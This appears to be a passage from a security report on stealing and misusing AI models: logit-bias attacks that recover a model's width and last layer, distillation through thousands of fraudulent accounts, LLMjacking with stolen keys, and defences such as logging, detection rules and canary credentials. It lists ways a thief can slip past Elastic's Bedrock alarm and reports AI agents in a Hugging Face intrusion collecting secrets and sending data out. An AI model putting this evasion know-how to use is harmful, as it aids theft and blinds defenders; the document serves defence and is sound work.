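The attacker sees only the three columns of scores. Column C equals column A plus twice column B. The attacker can work this out from the first two rows and then predict column C in the other three: 4 + 6 = 10, 7 + 8 = 15 and 2 − 2 = 0. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B. Five scores could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the hidden width is 2.

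The same reasoning works for a real model. The attacker collects score lists until new ones stop adding independent directions, and the number of directions is the width. Because of rounding errors, no real list is an exact mixture of the others, so the researchers measured the strength of each direction and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they measured it as 2,047, give or take one.

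The score lists also reveal the last layer's weights, though not exactly. In the example, columns A and B form a five-by-two table, the same shape as the weights. This table equals the true weights multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The attacker can't fully determine that matrix, because a model with doubled weights and halved hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow the possibilities using the model's normalisation step, which keeps hidden vectors on a sphere. This rules out doubling but still allows rotations and reflections.

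### What the 2024 attack recovered

Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. It also let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score by adding a number called a bias, for example to block unwanted words.

Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to bring unlikely tokens into the top five. For example, an attacker might add 20 to a token's score and find that its log-probability is now 8 higher than that of the usual top token. Without the bias, its score must be 12 lower than the top token's. One request can measure four tokens this way, so measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests for each prompt. Finding the model's width takes fewer because the attacker only has to measure slightly more tokens than the width.

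OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

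OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The paper is inconsistent about how many models had their last layer recovered. According to the text, the full attack worked on all five, but according to the results table, the researchers didn't run it on three of them, to protect the weights. The table is more specific and gives measured errors only for ada and babbage, so the evidence supports recovery of the last layer from those two models.

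The researchers didn't recover any other layer and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer would have about 410 million weights. That would be only about 6% of the total if the model had seven billion weights, as they thought likely.

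Their figure of 4,096 is partly a guess. The drop in their data came between 4,600 and 4,650, and they rounded down because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the count.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that the space of possible scores can identify a model, and can even distinguish versions saved at different points in the same training run. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, and an attacker could use it to decide when to retest an old attack.

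### After providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested removing the bias, or at least refusing requests that combined a bias with probabilities, because the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) explores another option, which is to alter the scores slightly so that an attacker can't count the independent directions. The changes must be small enough to leave the model useful.

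It is unclear how quickly providers closed the gap. *Better Language Model Inversion* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's API still offered both a bias and the probability of the most likely token. An attacker could use these to work out other tokens' scores, though each score took several requests. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias and returned a probability only for the token the model output.

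Ellis and colleagues developed a method, NightVision, for these restricted interfaces. It sends strange mixtures of characters that make the model spread probability over many possible next tokens, and repeats each one many times to collect those probabilities. It estimates the model's width using only the tokens that appeared after most of the prompts. It then estimates the number of layers and the total number of weights from how response time grows with prompt length.

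On 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by an average of 23%. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For larger models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average error was about 40%. Estimates of the total number of weights in these larger models were off by about 65% on average, so a 10-billion-parameter model could be mistaken for one with 16 billion.

NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed with the older kind of interface. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. At the 500,000 tokens a minute that Sysdig assumed for a stolen Bedrock account, a thief using one region would need about a year and a half. The researchers haven't tested NightVision on a commercial API, where changing loads on the provider's machines could disturb the timings.

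Someone who only wants to know roughly how big a model is may have an easier option. Ellis and colleagues describe another method from 2026, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which involves asking a model about obscure facts that it can't work out by reasoning. Larger models can memorise more of these facts, so the number of correct answers indicates the model's size. The method needs only the model's text output, so restricting access to probabilities doesn't stop it.

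### Copying behaviour through accounts

A competitor can get much of a model's value without breaking in or recovering any of its weights, by using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it with another company's model generally breaks that company's terms of service.

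Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could look like an ordinary busy customer.

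The developers mostly wanted Claude's coding, reasoning and use of tools. In some requests, they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model steps to imitate as well as results. In others, they asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

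Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It describes this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The patterns it describes, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, are good evidence of coordination, but outsiders have less evidence of who was behind it.

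Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Google says it detected the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, and observes that people who once had to break in to steal this kind of technology can now imitate it through legitimate API access.

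The markets for distillation and stolen access may overlap. According to Anthropic, the developers used resale services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Anthropic doesn't mention stolen keys, but a reseller could use them to serve the same customers. A company whose key was stolen would then pay for its competitor's training data and might appear responsible for the distillation.

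### Which facts change an attacker's next step

A model's hidden width mainly interests competitors, and even they can't do much with it. Carlini and colleagues concede that learning the last layer appears to have "no immediate practical consequences". Finlayson and colleagues argue that the width alone doesn't help a competitor rebuild or improve a model. The width roughly indicates the model's size, and so what it costs to run, but knowing it wouldn't change what an intruder does when looking for something to steal or alter.

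A model's name is often public, but it is more useful than a classifier's output categories. The name affects both a reseller's price and an attacker's choice of methods, while the categories matter mainly to someone trying to fool the classifier.

The value of a system prompt to an intruder depends on what the application can do. A simple chatbot's prompt may contain little more than a tone of voice and a list of forbidden subjects, which a competitor could imitate by using the product. An agent's prompt can describe its tools, the systems they connect to and the conditions under which it will act. An intruder can use those details to decide which system to try next and how to phrase a request that the agent will accept. The prompt doesn't give the intruder permission to use the tools, so strict permissions limit the harm if it leaks.

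Stolen fine-tuning data can be valuable immediately, since it may contain customer records that an intruder can sell or use for extortion. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the risk from distillation falls mainly on developers and service providers, including smaller companies with specialised products, such as a model tuned for financial analysis. Distillation doesn't give a competitor the customer records or harm the model's ordinary users.

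A copy of the weights is useful to both kinds of attacker. A competitor avoids the cost of training, while a fraudster can test forged insurance claims on the copy until it accepts one. The insurer could log every failed attempt made through its endpoint, but it can't see attempts made on the fraudster's own machine.

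## Detecting the search and limiting what it finds

An insurer can make its model harder for a fraudster to find, and it may notice the search before the copying starts, but it can't see what the fraudster does with a copy. A sensible order is to list what exists, require logins, narrow permissions, restrict the network, keep logs, set alarms and plan the response, because each step makes the later ones easier.

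Much of the published advice comes from companies that sell security products, including Microsoft (Defender), Wiz and Elastic (monitoring software), and AWS (threat detection). Their cheapest recommendations, such as requiring a login, are the easiest to trust because the companies earn nothing from them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from a non-profit research organisation, also recommends access controls, monitoring and logging.

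### Listing what exists

A company can't protect a model server it doesn't know it has. Wiz reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software and 63% run self-hosted models. Google advises companies to track all the data, code, models and data-transformation tools in their AI applications. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) also puts an inventory first, and includes the cloud roles, data sources and encryption keys attached to each resource. Nuth heads cloud product marketing at Tenable, which sells software that compiles such inventories.

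The security team can find many of the organization's machine learning resources the way an intruder would, by scanning the internal network for model servers and checking which models each cloud account can call. For each item, it helps to record the owner, who can read it, who can change it and whether access is logged. Model files also need a recorded digest to compare against in later checks for tampering.

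### Logins on internal services too

Wiz advises companies to treat any AI service that is open to the internet without a login as already compromised. Microsoft recommends requiring authentication on both a gateway's API and its administration pages. Internal services need it too, because the outer firewall no longer stops an intruder who is inside the network.

Developers are right that logins slow them down. Somebody has to issue, replace and cancel the keys, and an expired key can stop a training run overnight. Suppose 200 developers each spend 15 minutes on setup and five minutes a month afterwards. That takes 250 hours in the first year, or $25,000 at $100 an hour. METR lost more than that per day while a thief was using its key. If a working login prevents a $600,000 theft, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a theft is above about 4%.

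Good defaults can remove much of the effort. A developer who works on one machine can keep Ollama's default setting, a shared server can sit behind a proxy that uses the company's existing sign-in, and cloud programs can use roles instead of keys. Other defaults need changing. Nuth points out, for example, that Amazon SageMaker notebooks have direct internet access unless the owner turns it off. A central team can fix such settings once in a template instead of asking every developer to remember them.

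### Permissions and separate keys

A case that Wiz identified on 26 November 2024 provides the best evidence that a preventive control stopped a real intruder. The intruder used stolen keys in several AWS environments, created users with permission to call Bedrock models and went through the process for enabling models. The intruder gained administrator access in one environment, but the attempts to run models still failed.

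Wiz credits service control policies, which are limits an organisation sets centrally on its AWS accounts. They apply even to an account's administrators. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* suggests using one to deny model use wherever the organisation doesn't need it. This should cause little disruption in an account that never runs models. The policy would not stop an administrator from reading the account's storage or secrets, so it defends against LLMjacking more than against data theft.

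Where applications do need models, Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. A limit of $500 a day would have capped a three-week theft at $10,500. But the limit has to be above normal use, so it would help a small team much more than a heavy user like METR.

Microsoft also recommends keeping provider keys in a secrets vault instead of environment variables, and restricting the gateway's database account to the tables it needs. Both measures are sensible, but neither would have fully protected the LiteLLM gateway in the case Microsoft described. The gateway has to read the two tables that the intruder copied, and it must fetch keys from the vault to use them. An intruder who runs code as the gateway could do both, although the vault's log might record it.

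Excessive permissions are common, according to Tenable figures that Nuth cites. Of organisations using SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook machine with root (full administrator) access. Of organisations using Bedrock, 14% hadn't explicitly blocked public access to at least one training bucket, and 5% had at least one bucket with overly broad permissions. These are percentages of organisations, so the 91% includes any company with root access on just one of its hundreds of notebooks. A bucket without an explicit block isn't necessarily public.

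Elastic recommends removing permanent cloud credentials from machines that process outsiders' files and blocking those machines' access to the metadata service. It also advises against sharing one administrator identity across several clusters, which was how the agents at Hugging Face spread so widely.

### Network limits

A gateway needs to contact little besides a few model providers. Microsoft therefore recommends blocking all outgoing traffic, including direct connections to IP addresses, except to approved services. Such a block would probably have stopped the altered RAGFlow code from sending captured keys to the intruder's server.

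Attackers can still send stolen data out through an approved service. The agents at Hugging Face used ordinary public sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, and a company can't easily block Hugging Face if its developers download models from it. Microsoft also advises logging and filtering DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, because attackers can hide small amounts of data in the names they look up.

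### Logs that survive the intruder

Krebs on Security (2024) reports that none of the AWS customers in Permiso's investigations had enabled full logging of their models, so they couldn't see what the thieves had asked the models for. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the logging setting covers one account in one region, and AWS delivers the logs only to storage in the same account and region. An owner therefore has to enable logging in every region where the account can call models. An intruder who becomes an administrator may be able to delete both the setting and the stored logs, so the owner should also copy the logs to a separate account.

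Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces an Elastic alarm for changes to this setting. Administrators sometimes change it to move logs to a new location, so whoever answers the alarm should check that the company still monitors the new location. Nuth would also treat any request to read the setting as a strong sign of attack. Software that checks whether logging is on presumably makes the same request, so a company would first have to exclude its own scanners.

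Model logs contain prompts and replies, which may be as sensitive as the documents they draw on, so the logs need their own tight access controls. They also don't record who read the training data. To track that, the owner has to turn on file-level logging for the buckets that hold it.

### Evidence for MITRE's mitigations

MITRE's ATLAS lists countermeasures but doesn't measure how well they work. The last column of this table gives the closest evidence from the incidents and experiments in earlier sections.

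| ATLAS mitigation | What MITRE advises | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control access at rest (M0005) | Limit registries and training data to approved users | No measurement |
| Control access in production (M0019) | Require identity checks on model endpoints | Strangers left traces on many open Ollama servers, but Rapid7 had no comparison group with logins |
| Limit query volume (M0004) | Cap requests per user, key or device | Weak against the distillation of Claude, which used about 24,000 accounts |
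| Limit resource consumption (M0036) | Cap cost, running time and tool calls | No measurement |
| Obscure a predictive model's outputs (M0002) | Return fewer or less precise scores | Related evidence from language models: with restricted scores, finding the width took 12 to 190 times as many tokens |
| Verify artifacts (M0014) | Compare files with their digests | Hugging Face used this to check its packages; it misses changes made before the official build |
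| Keep a bill of materials and dataset history (M0023, M0025) | Record every component and every change to the data | No measurement |
| Log model activity (M0024) | Record inputs, outputs and agents' actions | One reselling tool avoids AWS keys with logging on |
| Separate agent components (M0032) | Isolate tools and start from clean images | No measurement |

A lack of data on how well a control works is a poor reason to skip it if it is inexpensive. The missing data matters more when the control is expensive or a company has to choose between two. MITRE acknowledges that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or that run on a copied model.

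### An alarm for two calls in sequence

Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alarm when someone uses the same long-term key to list models and then run one within 15 minutes. AWS marks long-term keys with the prefix AKIA, and both calls must succeed. Either action is normal by itself, but Elastic reasons that production software almost always uses a role with short-lived credentials, so using a long-term key to list models and immediately run one is unusual.

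The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the previous half hour of logs. Because the logs also take time to arrive, an alarm can come more than ten minutes after the first model call. That is fast enough to stop most of a long theft, but not the first few calls.

A thief can avoid the rule in several ways, some of them by accident:

- Waiting 16 minutes between the two calls, or making them with different keys, breaks the sequence.
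- Calling a model by name without listing the models first means the sequence never starts.
- Temporary credentials from a stolen role don't have the AKIA prefix.
- A failed call doesn't count, so the request for minus one token in May 2024 would not have completed the sequence.
- AWS names eight calls that run models on Bedrock or SageMaker, and the rule covers four of them.

A separate alarm for a burst of failed calls would cover part of this gap. Somebody also has to update the list of calls when AWS adds a new one, as it did with Converse in 2024.

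### How many alarms would be false

Elastic expects false alarms from developers who are trying out Bedrock. Even a small error rate can produce many of them, because developers use models far more often than thieves do. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

In a year, thieves start 20 Bedrock sessions with a company's long-term keys, and staff start 10,000. The rule flags 16 of the thieves' sessions (80%) and 200 of the staff's (2%), so only 16 of its 216 alarms, about 7%, are real.

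The company then adds two facts about each key. In 75% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, the key had never been used with Bedrock before. In 75% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the request came from a network where the key had never been used.

| Condition for an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists models, then calls one | 16 | 200 | 7% | 4 |
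| Also has no history on Bedrock | 12 | 20 | 38% | 8 |
| Also comes from a new network | 12 | 10 | 55% | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |

The last row multiplies the percentages, which assumes the two facts are independent. With both conditions, staff investigate ten alarms a year instead of 216, but they miss more than half the thefts. It would be better to keep all 216 alarms and use the extra facts to decide which to investigate first.

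A key's history may help less than the table suggests. Elastic says developers tend to trigger the rule when they first explore the models, when their keys have no history on Bedrock either. If half the false alarms came from such keys, the second row would have 100 false alarms and only 11% of its alarms would be real. Location is probably a better clue, although a thief can hide it. The intruder in Wiz's 2024 case used a commercial VPN, which hides a user's real IP address, and an employee may use the same VPN while travelling.

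If a company moves all its software and developers from long-term keys to roles, any use of Bedrock with a long-term key becomes suspicious, whatever the sequence of calls.

AWS sells an automated version of the history check, called GuardDuty AI Protection. It became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026). The service tracks which models each identity normally calls, from which networks and with what software, and how many tokens it uses, then reports large departures from that pattern. AWS gives these reports a default severity of Low, so a company that alerts staff outside working hours only for high-severity reports would not learn of a weekend theft until Monday. AWS doesn't publish a false alarm rate. The token check would also be less useful for METR and other heavy users.

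### When a model server starts a shell

Another kind of alarm goes off when a program starts another program that it normally wouldn't. A model gateway, for example, rarely needs to start a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a download tool, so if it does, an intruder may be running code on it. Wiz recommends this check because it works whichever flaw the intruder used.

Microsoft published a search of this kind for LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra. It looks for cases where one of these programs starts a shell, download tool or Python with a command that mentions something suspicious, such as the gateway's environment variables or database address. It checks the command because some of these programs start others legitimately. Kestra routinely runs scripts, and LiteLLM can start tool servers. Microsoft says the search produces few false alarms but gives no figures.

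The search would have detected the LiteLLM intrusion while the intruder was collecting keys. It might also have caught the installation of the altered RAGFlow code. It would have missed the later theft of keys, because the altered code ran inside RAGFlow without having to start another program. The company would need an alarm for changes to the application's files or for connections to unfamiliar servers to detect that theft.

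### Matching rules to the Hugging Face intrusion

Elastic matched the stages of the July 2026 intrusion to rules it already offered. This table describes some of those rules in words and adds a way each could fail.

| What the agents did | Elastic's alarm | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on a dataset worker | The worker starts a shell, download tool or decoder | The code stays inside the worker's own process |
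| Collected secrets | A program searches environment variables or reads token files | The worker reads its own settings, as it normally does |
| Tested stolen credentials | A first identity check on AWS, or permission checks from unfamiliar software | The intruder imitates familiar software |
| Took over nodes | A new container has access to the machine's disk | Staff ignore it because some monitoring tools need the same access |
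| Sent data out | A connection to an unfamiliar or file-sharing site | The intruder uses a site the company already trusts |

Elastic warns against trusting everything that an approved agent or dataset worker starts. A company might reasonably silence alerts about routine software installation on a machine that runs one of these programs, but it should keep alerts about stolen credentials and unusual connections. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over a trusted program also escapes monitoring.

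The mapping shows that a rule exists for most stages, but not that the rules would have stopped the agents. Elastic worked from public reports, tested its alert-grouping product on simulated data, and doesn't claim complete coverage. Hugging Face's own systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody acted on them in time. More rules would not have solved that problem and could have made it worse by adding alerts to the queue.

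### Canary credentials and decoy datasets

A canary credential avoids most false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The owner leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a settings file or a notebook folder, and gets an alert when somebody tries to use it.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test in which visitors took 52 sets of AWS credentials from decoy servers between 29 August and 3 September 2026. One visitor's script searched for cloud keys and the settings files of AI coding tools, and disguised its requests as those of well-known AI companies' web crawlers. On the first day, it took 17 sets and tried to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model with them ten seconds later. The thieves in Entro's experiment took much longer, but they first had to find the keys on public websites.

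The canary keys belonged to a role with a policy that denied everything, so every attempt to run a model failed. AWS still returned the key's identity when a second operator requested it, which makes a canary look genuine at first. The error message for a blocked model call includes the policy's name, which ends in "DenyAll". A thief who reads it may recognise the trap, but only after triggering the alert.

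In one case, hrbrmstr received an alarm about a key even though the decoys' logs didn't show the machine that had taken it. Canary keys can therefore reveal a theft that other monitoring missed. If each hiding place has a different key, the alarm also shows where the intruder has been.

The control requires one policy document, according to hrbrmstr, plus the time of whoever answers the alarms. It is less certain that an alarm arrives before the attacker has finished, because the thief took ten seconds to use the keys and hrbrmstr doesn't report how long the alarms took to arrive. The test also used decoys on the public internet, so it is weak evidence of how often canaries catch intruders inside a company. Security software that tests the keys it finds could also set off a false alarm.

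A decoy dataset works the same way. The owner creates a bucket with a tempting name, fills it with invented records and sets an alarm for any attempt to open a file. File-level logging for one unused bucket costs very little. The owner has to exclude backup and indexing programs, which read everything, and make sure that nobody trains a model on the decoy. None of the intrusions described so far was discovered through a decoy dataset, so the case for using one is based more on reasoning than on results.

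### What each alarm would catch

| Alarm | Stage it detects | Where it would probably have worked | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists models, then calls one | First use of a model | Long-term AWS keys stolen for resale | Failed calls and stolen roles |
| Unusual use for this identity | Continued use of models | A quiet key that suddenly runs up a large bill | Thieves who blend in with heavy use |
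| Server starts a shell | Running code on the server | The LiteLLM gateway in Microsoft's account | Code that stays inside the application |
| Canary credential | Testing stolen keys | The public buckets of November 2025, if one had contained a canary | Intruders who read a key but don't use it |
| Decoy dataset | Opening or copying data | Wholesale copying of buckets | Intruders who already know which dataset they want |

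In the November 2025 intrusion, an analyst who answered an early alarm within half an hour could have prevented the misuse of models, because the first model call came 58 minutes in. Nuth argues that no human analyst could have reacted in time, but bases this on the eight minutes the intruder took to gain administrator rights.

None of these alarms would reliably catch an intruder who only reads. The intruder in the insurer example would have triggered none of them, even if the key she saw had been a canary, because she didn't use it. If the vector store accepts requests from the notebook server without a login, she could search the company's documents too, and the store might keep no record of it. Logging every file opened would help, but an analyst's ordinary work would produce similar records. Keeping customer records, old keys and addresses off the notebook server is a more dependable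 defence.

### The order of response

A company that suspects a search should first preserve the logs, then revoke the intruder's access, and then check what the intruder could have changed. If it starts by deleting servers and accounts, it may destroy the evidence of which keys and data the intruder found.

Preserving the evidence means copying cloud logs to an account the intruder can't reach and saving an image of each affected machine. This should take minutes. A ten-minute delay would cost about $200 at the rate of METR's loss, and more than $20,000 in the worst case from Google's investigators. Because disabling a key doesn't erase its history, a company losing money that fast should disable the key at once and copy the logs immediately afterwards.

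AWS's *Remediating potentially compromised Amazon credentials* starts by identifying the affected identity and the call that raised the alarm. As a next step, Elastic recommends reviewing every model call made with the key before and after the alarm, and checking whether the key was also used to access storage, servers or stored secrets. The company should replace every credential the intruder could have read, including those with no sign of misuse. It also needs to end any sessions that use temporary credentials, because those credentials can outlast the key that created them.

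If the intruder altered the software that handles keys, as in the RAGFlow case, the company must rebuild that software before entering new keys. It should also confirm that each old key no longer works. LiteLLM's team marked its exposed keys for cancellation but left the master key active, and an attacker used it more than four months later.

The company can then compare its data, prompts and models with copies from before the intrusion, starting with whatever the intruder had permission to change. System prompts come first because they are quick to check and affect every user. Model files in both the registry and the storage bucket need to be checked against their recorded digests. The company also needs to check retrieved passages against the original documents, and training data against its change history.

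The clean copies and digests must come from storage the intruder couldn't write to. An intruder who can replace a model file can also replace a digest stored beside it so that the two match. If the company has no trustworthy copy of its training data, it can go back to an older model or retrain on data from a source it can verify. Both are expensive, so the company should make a protected copy in advance.
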